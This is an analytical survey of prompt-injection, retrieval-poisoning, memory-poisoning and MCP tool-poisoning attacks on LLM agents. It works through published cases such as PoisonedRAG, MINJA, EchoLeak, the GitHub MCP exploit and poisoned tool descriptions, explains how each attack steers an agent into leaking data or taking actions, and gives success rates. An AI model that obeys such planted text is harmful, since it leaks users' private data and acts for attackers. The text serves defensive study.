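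Saved notes persist after a session ends, so their labels must persist too. *MemLineage* (2026) reports that some systems discard labels when a run finishes, and it instead attaches the label to the saved memory entry. *Kairos* labels more conservatively, giving anything the agent writes the combined label of everything the agent has read up to that point.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for model outputs may be too conservative. One remedy they describe is to find the messages that actually influenced an output and regenerate it from those alone. They also let a label record how much information could have passed, such as the single bit in a yes-or-no answer. Some defences use labels to block tool calls, but an analyst can also work out the labels on paper for any agent.

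### What one web page can influence

Suppose the site owner can write to only one page. The analyst marks that page untrusted and the other twelve inputs in the support assistant's inventory trusted, then applies the rule until no label changes.

| Stage | Inputs that become untrusted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Web page | The owner writes it |
| Content | Saved notes, conversation summaries, second agent's report, refund tool's output, error messages and logs | They contain or respond to what the assistant wrote after reading the page |
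| Selection | Tickets, customers' display names, email, knowledge-base passages | The page may influence which of them the assistant opens or searches for |
| People | Employee's requests | The employee reads the assistant's reply before writing the next request |

Eleven of the thirteen inputs end up untrusted. The exceptions are the system prompt and the refund tool's description, which were also the only two inputs in the earlier inventory that a customer could not write to.

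The site owner controls these eleven inputs to very different degrees. The owner can put any text on the page, but only what the model copies or paraphrases gets into a saved note. In the selection stage, the owner may influence which ticket the assistant opens but cannot change the ticket's text. Counting only explicit influence leaves six inputs, the page and the five in the content stage. Software cannot track influence through the people stage, because it cannot label ideas in an employee's mind.

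The order of events also matters, so a refund that the assistant issued before it fetched the page remains trusted. If the assistant writes nothing to memory or other stored data after the fetch, the influence that the software tracks ends with the session.

### Why testing one input gives only a lower bound

Let *W* be the set of inputs an attacker can write to, and let *V*(*W*) be the best success rate that any attack using those inputs can achieve. Now give the attacker some additional inputs, so that the set grows to *W*′. The attacker can still use the best attack on *W* and leave the new inputs alone. Therefore,

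if *W* ⊆ *W*′, then *V*(*W*) ≤ *V*(*W*′)

Giving an attacker more writable inputs never makes their best attack less effective, provided that the goal, the agent and its defences stay the same and the attacker can ignore the new inputs. Under the same conditions, this also holds when the attacker can write more text or knows more.

A typical test uses one payload in one input, *x*. If *x* belongs to *W*, then

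ASR of the tested payload in *x* ≤ *V*({*x*}) ≤ *V*(*W*)

The first inequality holds because a better payload may exist, and the second because the attacker may have better inputs to use. If a payload in tickets succeeds 5% of the time in a test, an attacker who can write to both tickets and web pages can achieve at least 5%, but the test sets no upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

Testing several inputs separately improves the bound. Sakib and colleagues define worst-surface risk as the higher of the success rates for tool outputs and tool descriptions. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 65.8 percentage points above the rate for tool outputs alone. But even the highest single-input rate can understate the risk, because an attacker may combine inputs. *CoRedSkill* (2026) tested attacks spread over three skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. The attacks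 never succeeded when the attacker controlled one skill, but they succeeded in 36.6% of cases with two and in all cases with three. Because the attacks were designed to use several skills together, these figures show that combinations can matter but not how often they do.

The inequalities concern true success rates, which a small test can overestimate. If an attack succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts, the measured rate is 40%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. The lower end of the interval is the safer lower bound to report. Taking the highest of several measured rates makes overestimation more likely, because that rate may be highest partly by luck.

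The ordering can fail when the attacker follows a fixed procedure. Dahal and Xiong planted either one or five passages for each question in the documents their system searched. Without a defence, the attacker's target appeared in 60 of 100 answers with one passage and in 96 with five. With the TrustRAG filter, it appeared in 60 answers with one passage and 32 with five. By this count, an attacker who could plant five passages would have done better against this filter by planting one.

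The size of that reversal depends on the scoring, because many answers mentioned the target only to reject it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target, the endorsement rate with the filter was about 11% for one passage and 10% for five, among questions with clear verdicts. By that measure, the extra passages did not help the attacker and lowered the rate only slightly. Neither result contradicts the inequality, because an optimal attacker could always plant just one passage.

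### From success rates to risk

Even a perfect measurement of *V*(*W*) would not show how likely an attack is to cause harm in a real deployment, because it takes the attacker's access for granted. The chance of harm from one attempt is the product of four probabilities:

risk = P(writing) × P(delivery, given writing) × P(compliance, given delivery) × P(effect, given compliance)

These factors correspond to the four questions that an ASR alone can obscure. The stages need not be independent, because each probability is conditional on the previous stage succeeding. But all four must describe the same attack on the same agent, so multiplying a delivery rate from one study by a compliance rate from another can give a meaningless number.

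Agents can differ in how often they encounter a payload, even when it stays in the same place. *MobileProbe* (2026) tested agents that operate mobile phones. When experts fixed the payload locations in advance, the share of runs in which an agent missed the payload differed by up to 10.8 percentage points between agents. Choosing locations from each agent's own path through the task reduced the gap to 2.4 points. Without such a correction, an agent may look safer only because it didn't open the screen containing the payload.

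Delivering hostile text to a model also does not guarantee that the model will obey it. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 planted documents reached the top five search results, but the tests confirmed no case in which a model obeyed one. Some judgments remained unresolved. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) sorted 14,560 runs by outcome. The agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of them, and in another 21.6% the hostile text reached the model but did not produce even partial compliance. The attack fully succeeded in 5.6%. The rate of partial success was 2.0% under one scoring method and 7.3% under another.

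Attacks that persist need another factor, because the agent must save the payload and later act on it. Xu and colleagues multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first. In their tests with scheduled tasks, Qwen3-235B saved the payload in 93.3% of cases and later acted on it in 89.3% of those, for an overall success rate of 83.3%. This is the chance that the attack works at least once, and a scheduled task may then repeat the harm every day.

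The following example uses invented numbers. An attacker wants the support assistant to issue a false refund and has three possible inputs. Half of all false refunds go through before anyone stops them. The compliance column gives the conditional ASR, where an attack counts as successful if the assistant makes the refund call.

| Input | Writing | Delivery | Compliance (conditional ASR) | Effect | Risk per attempt |
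|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool's description | 1% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Web page linked in a ticket | 100% | 20% | 15% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Ticket text | 100% | 90% | 5% | 50% | 2.25% |

The tool description has by far the highest conditional ASR but the lowest risk, because an outsider would have to break into the refund provider to change it. Ticket text has the lowest conditional ASR but the highest risk. A retailer that used conditional ASR to decide what to protect first would protect these inputs in reverse order of risk.

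Guo and colleagues found a case in which conditional ASR was high but delivery was low. A coding agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro often complied when it read a payload in a project's README or TODO file. But it opened those files in under 5% of its runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. The overall success rate for the documentation files would therefore have stayed below 5% even if the agent had always complied. A code or data file opened in 77% of runs would reach 5% with a conditional ASR of only about 6.5%. The high conditional rate for documentation is uncertain because it comes from very few runs.

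The risk also depends on the number of attempts. If a customer in the invented example submitted 100 tickets with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false refund would be about 90%. Identical tickets would probably succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be lower unless the customer varied the text. The ranking also depends on who the attacker is. If the refund provider were hostile, its chance of writing to the tool description would be 100%, and the risk from that input would rise from 0.3% to 30%.

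## What can an attacker do by writing to a retrieval store or to memory?

The support assistant is likely to open any ticket a customer sends, but it reads a passage planted in the retailer's knowledge base only if a search returns it. An agent usually retrieves its own saved notes through a similar search. Published success rates for attacks on these stores often measure only some of the steps between planting text and causing harm.

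### How a search selects passages

A retrieval store is an indexed collection of documents from which a system fetches passages relevant to a query. Adding those passages to a model's context before it answers is known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software first runs every passage through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a query *q* arrives, the software embeds it too and scores each passage *d*, often by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

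s(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*) / (‖*E*(*q*)‖ ‖*E*(*d*)‖)

The *k* passages with the highest scores go into the context. If an employee asks how long refunds take, a planted passage about delivery times will probably score lower than the retailer's real articles on refunds, whatever instructions it contains.

A planted document therefore has to meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The search must select the text for the target question, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict. For example, a copy of the question would score very highly in the search but give the model no reason to answer wrongly. *PoisonedRAG* solves this by joining two pieces of text, one written for each condition.

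### Retrieval-stage and agent-stage success

Each test has its own success rate. The retrieval rate, *R*, is the share of target queries for which the search returns the planted text. The agent-stage rate, *A*, is the share of those retrievals after which the attacker gets the desired answer or action, so it is a conditional ASR. The overall rate is *R* × *A*, which covers the delivery and compliance factors of the risk product.

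Reporting only *R* can make an attack look much more effective than it is. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of the target questions, the retriever returned only those copies, but the attacker's answer appeared for only 3% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset.

Reporting only *A* hides the opposite failure, in which too little of the planted text is retrieved. Zou and colleagues also planted the false claims without the text meant to get them retrieved. On Natural Questions, these claims made up about half of the retrieved passages and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions, compared with 97% for the full attack. On HotpotQA, they made up 99% of the retrieved passages and the attack succeeded on every question. Whether false claims need added text to be retrieved can therefore depend on the store.

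### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

The attacker in PoisonedRAG chooses a question and a wrong answer for the model to give, then adds five texts to the retrieval store. The attacker cannot read the store or query the model, and in the harder version of the test also knows nothing about the embedding model. The planted texts state a falsehood in ordinary prose and need not contain instructions.

Zou and colleagues tried this on 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the harder version succeeded on 97% of questions with a store of 2.7 million texts, 99% with 5.2 million and 91% with 8.8 million. The stores' size offered little protection because almost none of the texts were about the question. The system also retrieved five passages, the same number that the attacker planted. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's,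 so the model received hardly any evidence for the right answer.

An attacker who can plant only one text has a harder task, because the model reads it beside genuine passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) imposes that limit and reports better results than earlier attacks on several datasets. In Dahal and Xiong's tests without defenses, one planted passage worked much less often than five.

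*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that look up past examples before they act. The attacker writes a few false examples to the store and gets a short trigger phrase into the user's request. An optimisation procedure chooses the phrase so that the embedding of any request containing it is close to those of the false examples and far from those of everything else in the store. The agent handles requests without the phrase almost normally. The procedure needs access to the embedding model, although the phrases often worked on other embedding models.

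The attack needed 20 planted records among about 23,000 for a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 for an agent that handles health records. On average, the search returned only planted records in 81.2% of tests. The agent then produced the target action in 59.4% of those cases, and the intended harm, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests. The average attack success rate of above 80% in the abstract matches only the retrieval rate.

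The 62.6% is also hard to interpret. In one configuration, the health-records agent retrieved only planted records in every test and produced the target action in 21.5%, yet the intended harm occurred in 65.6%. So in at least 44% of tests, the harm occurred without the action that was supposed to cause it. The main comparison gives no harm rate for unattacked agents, so ordinary mistakes may account for part of the figure.

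### Who can write to a store?

AgentPoison assumes a lot of access, because its trigger must appear in the user's request and an outsider can seldom add words to that. A customer's sentence might supply the trigger if an employee pasted it into the support assistant, but the customer could not count on that happening. PoisonedRAG needs only write access to the store. For stores built from Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that malicious edits could get into 6.5% of the documents. Anyone who hosts a website may be able to write to a store built from the web. For a company's private store, Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be an insider.

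EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, showed that an outsider can sometimes write to a company's store as well. Copilot is an assistant that searches its user's mail and files. In the threat model in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attacker has no account in the target organisation and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, the search could bring that email into the context along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put confidential details into the address of an image, which the chat window loaded automatically.

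EchoLeak did not require the employee to click anything. An earlier Copilot flaw that also began with an email, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), leaked data only if the user clicked a link. EchoLeak still depended on the employee using Copilot and on the search selecting the email. The case study doesn't report how often either happens, so it shows how easily an attacker can get write access but not how often such an email would work.

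Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the company knew of no exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The same paper describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a Gmail inbox, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In that case the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might have seen nothing.

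The public could write to the retailer's knowledge base in the same way if someone added the support inbox to its index. This would require no change to the assistant's tools, and the diagram would still show the search as a single internal source.

### Memory as a store the agent writes to

An agent with persistent memory writes the entries itself. It saves facts, preferences and past solutions from its sessions, and any of those sessions may have included hostile text.

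Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, a proposed defence, treat document retrieval as a form of memory, since in both cases a planted record enters the context when a search selects it. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, call the resemblance superficial. A document index is typically static, they argue, whereas memory grows with each session, so a planted record appears among different neighbours each time and its influence can fade. Memory also adds a saving stage at the start:

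overall rate = P(saved) × P(retrieved, given saved) × P(acted on, given retrieved)

AgentPoison skips the saving stage by letting the attacker edit the store directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, considered such access unrealistic and designed an attack, MINJA, that uses only ordinary queries. Suppose a hospital's agent stores each query with the reasoning it used to answer, and shows similar past cases to the model when a new query arrives. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a hint that A's data is now filed under patient B. The agent follows the hint and saves the query with its reasoning. The attacker repeats the query with shorter and shorter hints until the saved query looks normal but the saved reasoning still leads to B. When someone else asks about A, the agent retrieves these cases and may fetch B's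 prescription instead.

Across three kinds of agent running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of attempts to save a malicious record succeeded, and the attack then produced the malicious reasoning for 76.8% of victims' queries. Both figures depend on all users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hijack an account in a system with separate memories, but that requires much more than sending queries. The support assistant's customers could not use MINJA, because only employees query the assistant, but a dishonest employee could if all employees shared the saved notes.

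InjecMEM needs only one interaction and targets a topic, such as health, instead of a named person. Tian and colleagues report retrieval in up to 35.4% of cases and attack success of up to 76.6% on MemoryOS, a memory system. The second figure must count only cases where the record was retrieved, because a record that the search never returns cannot affect the answer. If both maxima came from the same configuration, the overall success rate would be about 27%. The attacker had full access to the underlying model, which an outsider would not have to a commercial model.

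### Saving, retrieving and acting

An attacker who can't query the agent may still get it to save a false memory by controlling a document it reads. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this sleeper memory poisoning. Text in the document leads the agent to save something false about its user, for example that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. The memory then has no effect until a later conversation.

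Pulipaka and colleagues paired realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories. For 200 of these, the attacker wanted the agent to take an action later. They tested saving separately from the later stages because a model that rarely saved false memories would otherwise have left too few cases to study in those stages. The table shows the results for those 200 memories when the model decided what to save. The last two columns cover a sample of later requests on a topic related to the false memory.

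| Model | Saved | Retrieved, given saved | Acted on, given retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

Multiplying the three rates for Sonnet 4.6 gives less than 4%, because it rarely saved the false memory. Judged by the last column alone, it would seem only somewhat safer than the other models. The paper puts the overall rate for related requests between 3% and 66%, depending on the model. For unrelated requests it was at most 5%, because the search returned the memory in only 13% to 18% of cases and the agent acted on a retrieved memory in only 6% to 17%. The paper's introduction wrongly describes the range of 60% to 89% as a retrieval rate, when the results show that it is the rate of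 acting after retrieval.

The saving rate depends partly on how documents and memory tools are presented. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented them in the style of Claude or Gemini. The researchers also tested the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 25 attacks that had already worked, and each assistant saved the false memory in 24 cases. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but the success rate overstates how often a new attack would work.

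Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 commercial model endpoints and scored separately whether the agent saved an injected instruction and whether it later acted on it. In the first of four sessions, the user asks the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them. The document store contains a false rule that requires the agent to forward outgoing email to the attacker's address. The next two sessions are unrelated, and in the fourth the user asks the agent to draft a status email. Leong counted the rule as stored only if the saved text contained the attacker's address, because some models called the save tool but saved something else.

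Seven endpoints sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so less often. Three others stored the address in most runs but never sent anything to it. That looked like resistance until Leong changed the final request, supplying the content of the email and asking the agent to send it:

| Model | Address stored (draft test) | Sent to attacker when asked for a draft | Sent to attacker when asked to send |
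|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 (control) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

In the draft test, the first three models almost never sent an email to anyone. The outcome also depended on what the models had saved. In the second test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 sent the email to the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where they had saved the rule as a plain instruction. They did so in none of the 23 runs where they had saved a warning, a note to verify the rule, or nothing containing the address. Leong ran the second test after seeing the first results and used only one wording, so it is more useful for explaining the earlier zeros than for estimating how often the attack succeeds.

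These tests can't show whether a planted document would be retrieved in a real search, because the store held three documents, two of them malicious, and nearly every search in a related test on open models returned all three. An earlier screening by Leong found no leaks in 210 runs on 21 models, but its store was empty, so no payload could reach the models.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems under realistic conditions in *MemoryDojo*. They added a payload to one tool output in an agent's first session and followed the agent through later tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model and an unoptimised payload, four systems saved some form of the payload in more than 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, did so in 61%. The systems differed more in how often they retrieved the payload, from 33% of later tasks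 for Graphiti to 90% for A-MEM. Once the payload was in the context, the agent acted on it in 14% to 24% of tasks.

Those memories were empty at the start, which favours the attacker. In a longer test that mixed several kinds of task, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. Saving rates hardly changed, but retrieval rates fell by more than 30 percentage points for A-MEM and another system, Memora. For the Letta system, retrieval fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack never influenced a later task. A new assistant may be easier to poison than one that has been in use for months.

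An attack that rarely succeeds on any one task can still succeed at least once in many runs. In Memora's filled memory, the attack succeeded in 5.3% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of runs. An agent that acts on the payload may also copy it into memory when it saves a record of what it did. In the first set of tests, between 18% and 40% of the retrievals that contained the payload included copies written in later sessions. Deleting the original note would have left those copies in place.

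### Is a retrieval store trusted?

Researchers disagree about how much trust retrieved text deserves. The agent in Leong's threat model trusts retrieved company documents. *Beyond Pattern Matching* calls retrieved text semi-trusted. Reddy and Gujral argue that Copilot should never have put email from outside senders directly beside internal documents, and that the model should give such text no authority.

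The best argument for trusting the knowledge base is that companies want agents to follow their written policies. If the support assistant ignored every instruction there, it could not apply the retailer's real refund rules. A false policy can look just like a real one, though its wording may give it away. When Leong showed the false compliance rule to three leading models and asked whether it was malicious, each flagged it all 50 times and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. But the test used only one malicious document, and an attacker could write a subtler one.

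"Semi-trusted" reasonably describes how hard it is to write to a store, which belongs in the estimate of risk. The label is a poor guide to what the text should be allowed to do after retrieval, because a planted knowledge-base article is just as hostile as a malicious ticket, even though an outsider may find it much harder to plant the article than to send the ticket.

Treating the whole store as untrusted is safer, but if that only means the model should ignore instructions found there, PoisonedRAG can still work because it plants false facts. An assistant that ignored every retrieved instruction could still tell an employee that customers have 90 days to claim a refund when the real limit is 30.

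With an integrity label on each document, the retrieval store doesn't need a single level of trust. A policy that only managers can edit would carry the managers' authority, while an indexed email would carry its sender's label. These labels would have separated the attacker's email from the internal files in EchoLeak. They would do less against MINJA, because the attacker is a legitimate user, whose malicious record would carry the same label as any colleague's. To defend against that attack, the retailer would also have to give each employee a separate memory.

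## Which parts of a tool can an attacker control?

An agent's software usually sends a tool's description to the model at every step, even in tasks that never use the tool. A passage in a retrieval store reaches the model only if a search returns it, and a tool's output only after the tool is called. When a paper assumes an attacker who "controls the tool output", the attacker may be the company that built the tool or a stranger whose comment the tool returns.

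### The parts of a tool

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer packages tools as an MCP server, which may run on the user's computer or on a remote machine. The agent's software, called the client, requests a list of tools from the server. Under the MCP specification, each entry has a name, a schema that defines the tool's parameters, and usually a description. It may also have annotations, which are the provider's claims about how the tool behaves. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake between client and server (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), but the model still needs the descriptions to choose a tool.

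If a call to the server fails, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing the model the error message so it can correct the arguments and try again. A later proposal, now final, extended this to rejected inputs, so the server can also add text to the context when, for example, the model sends a date in the wrong format.

| Part | When it enters the context | What an outsider can write | What the provider can write |
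|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Before any tool is chosen | Nothing | All of it |
| Description | Before any tool is chosen | Nothing | All of it |
| Parameter schema | Before any tool is chosen | Nothing | All of it |
| Code | Never; it runs when the agent calls the tool | Nothing | All of it |
| Returned fields | After a call | Fields that repeat outside text | All of them |
| Error messages | After a failed call | Any outside text the message repeats | All of them |

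The first three parts arrive together, but the model uses them at different times. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the model uses the description when planning, the schema when filling in arguments, and the response when choosing its next step.

Annotations can cause harm even if the model never reads them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes clients that might automatically approve a tool marked read-only if it comes from a trusted server, and ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. A malicious provider could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but the Model Context Protocol overview states that the protocol cannot enforce its safety principles.

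### The outsider and the provider

An outsider can put text into a legitimate tool's output by posting somewhere the tool reads. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official server. The researchers set up a user with one public code repository and several private ones, then filed a hostile issue (a bug report) on the public one, as anyone with a GitHub account could. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the hostile one and leaked private details, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, in a public pull request.

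The attacker in this case could write an issue but could not control the server's tool descriptions, its code or the user's permissions. Because the server worked as designed, Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem with a server patch. The attack depended on the model following instructions in the issue and on the user's settings, since Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call unless the user has chosen to always allow it.

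A tool's provider can do harm through the tool's code, without manipulating the model. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' emails to its developer's address. The developer had taken the code of an official server from Postmark, an email delivery company, and published it under the same name on npm, a public software package registry. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied every message to that address. Postmark had no part in the package and had not previously published its own server on npm.

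No hostile text reached a model in the Postmark case, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have reduced the leak. The number of victims is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 300 organisations were affected, assuming a fifth of them were in use. The email company Paubox put the total at 1,643 downloads before the developer deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail after the deletion.

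According to *MalTool* (2026), earlier work on malicious tools mostly studied how attackers use names and descriptions to get a tool installed and selected, and left malicious code largely unexplored.

The two attacks also differ in effort and reach. The outsider needs only an account and a few minutes to write a post, but reaches only agents that happen to read it. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) presents working examples of 12 kinds of malicious-server attack and reports that they take minimal effort to build. The provider's harder task is getting someone to install the server, which the Postmark impersonator did by using Postmark's name and releasing working versions first. The provider then reaches every agent that uses the server and receives whatever those agents send it.

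An attacker can also control a tool's whole response without controlling the tool itself. *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), a report from the security company CyberArk, describes a weather tool whose description and code are harmless, but which passes on whatever an outside weather service returns. An attacker who controls the service can answer a normal request with a fake error message asking for the contents of a private file. The agent reads the file, adds its contents to the date in the request and tries again. The service then returns the weather as usual.

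Evo-Attacker assumes an attacker who can replace whole tool outputs during a run, as a tool's provider or an intruder in the provider's systems could. A customer whose order comment appears in the refund tool's output has far less control.

### Poisoned descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) named the attack on descriptions "tool poisoning". The researchers built a calculator tool whose description contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents in an extra parameter. When a user asked the coding agent Cursor for a simple addition, the agent read the user's configuration file and a private login key, and sent both to the tool's server with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid the key.

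In a second experiment, the attack worked without the agent having to call the malicious tool. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious one that offered the calculator. The calculator's description contained a false rule about the email tool, and the agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. A log of the tools used would have listed only the email tool. The attack works because the agent reads the descriptions from all connected servers in the same context.

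Reviewing a tool's description before installation gives limited protection, because a server can change the description after the user approves it. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. The protocol lets servers change their tool lists and notify clients of the changes, but a malicious server has no reason to notify them. Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each description and check it before use. This would catch a changed description but would have missed the Postmark attack, which changed the code. Pinning the package to a reviewed version would have stopped that attack, although a client cannot pin code that runs on a remote server.

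Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) turned these demonstrations into a benchmark, *MCPTox*. They collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. For each case, they put the poisoned description in the system prompt beside the real tools of one server and recorded which tool the model tried to call and with what arguments. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used one of the real tools to carry out the malicious action.

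The cases follow three patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tool offers a common function, and a request for it triggers the attack | A clock whose description requires reading a private file first | 36.7% |
| The poisoned tool poses as a background check that applies to other tools | A "security check" before any file operation | 26.7% |
| The description changes an argument of another tool | A rule that redirects outgoing email | 46.7% |

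Changing an argument may work best because the model still calls the tool that the user's request needs. Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest at 72.8%. The highest refusal rate was below 3%. The strict definition of success leaves out some dangerous behaviour. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which would have run the provider's code in a real deployment.

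Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They have strong evidence for this on reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%, with similar jumps in the other Qwen3 models. The evidence on size is weaker, since Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than the smaller 8B model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer results do not fit the trend.

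Those newer results come from Shaikh and Montaruli, who tested 18 models in 12 agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) with 45 attack scenarios. Just over half of the scenarios targeted the tool's description. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but it was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attack as a prompt injection but still made the malicious call.

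Unlike MCPTox, this study ran the tools and checked whether a planted secret reached the attacker's server. The secret arrived in 12.1% of the successful attacks, or about 3% of all tests. In most of the other successful attacks, the agent made the attacker's tool call, but contact with the server was not confirmed. The 3% figure is therefore the better estimate of completed theft, while the overall attack success rate shows how often an attacker could steer a model.

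The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Nine of the 12 frameworks had rates between 23% and 26%. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any framework's code, but Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it happens to reject two tools with the same name.

A payload's wording also has to suit where it appears. Wang and colleagues took payloads from InjecAgent, a benchmark that puts attacks in tool outputs, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these payloads succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for descriptions written for the attack. This is probably because the InjecAgent payloads were bare commands, with nothing to connect them to a later request. Sakib and colleagues later compared tool outputs and descriptions using identical text.

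### Other fields, and getting chosen

A tool's provider writes other fields besides the description. Kosman put hostile text in several parts of a tool's schema and tested them in Cursor. When the text was in the field for a parameter's data type, Cursor rejected the tool as invalid. Text in the list of required parameters influenced the model, but Cursor blocked the resulting call. Two other attempts fully succeeded. One used an extra field that is not part of the standard schema, and the other used only a parameter name that suggested the contents of a private key file. These were demonstrations in one client, so they don't provide success rates, and a stricter or looser client could give different results. They show that a filter that checks only descriptions would miss some attacks.

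A provider can also use these fields to win calls from competing tools. When an agent has access to a large library of tools, the software often retrieves the few whose descriptions best match the request, and the model chooses among those. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, attack both steps with a method called ToolHijacker. The attacker cannot see the real library, search system or model, so builds substitutes for all three and looks for the tool entry *d* that wins most often:

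max<sub>*d*</sub> (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 𝟙[*M*(*q<sub>i</sub>*, Top-*k*(*q<sub>i</sub>*; *D* ∪ {*d*})) = *d*]

Here *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q<sub>m</sub>* are practice requests, *D* is the substitute library, and Top-*k* returns the *k* entries closest to a request. *M* is the substitute model's choice among them, and 𝟙 equals 1 when that choice is *d* and 0 otherwise. The attacker splits the description into two parts, one to get the entry retrieved and one to get it chosen, much as PoisonedRAG does with planted passages.

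With Llama-3.3-70B as the substitute, the attack got GPT-4o to choose its tool in 96.43% of tests on the MetaTool dataset. This result assumes that the malicious tool is already in the library. Being chosen does no harm by itself, but it gives the provider's code the arguments of each call. If the attack led the support assistant to choose a rival refund tool, the tool's owner would receive the customers' details without giving the model any instruction to steal them.

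### Skills and instruction files

Coding agents also load text that people write to direct them. Some of it is in instruction files in a project's folder, where anyone who can change the project can edit it. Some comes in skills, which are folders that contain an instruction document and often scripts. *SkillGate* (2026) contrasts skills, which stay loaded, with the temporary runtime data that carries most indirect injections.

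A skill's author has much the same control as a tool's provider, because the agent follows the skill's instructions and runs its scripts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill adds no new permissions but lets its author direct an agent that may already have access to files, passwords and a command line. The author can also list the tools that the skill uses, and in at least one major agent this list removes confirmation prompts for those tools without blocking any others. Half of the 6,309 skills in the study showed evidence that they could run system commands.

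Estimates of the share of skills that are hostile range from below 0.1% to about 20%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces and identified 82 (0.06%) that hid a malicious payload behind a legitimate function. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 hostile skills among 98,380 (0.16%). Both counts are probably too low, because the first team could not label its whole collection by hand and the second ran only the 4,287 skills that an initial screening had flagged, according to Pandey and colleagues.

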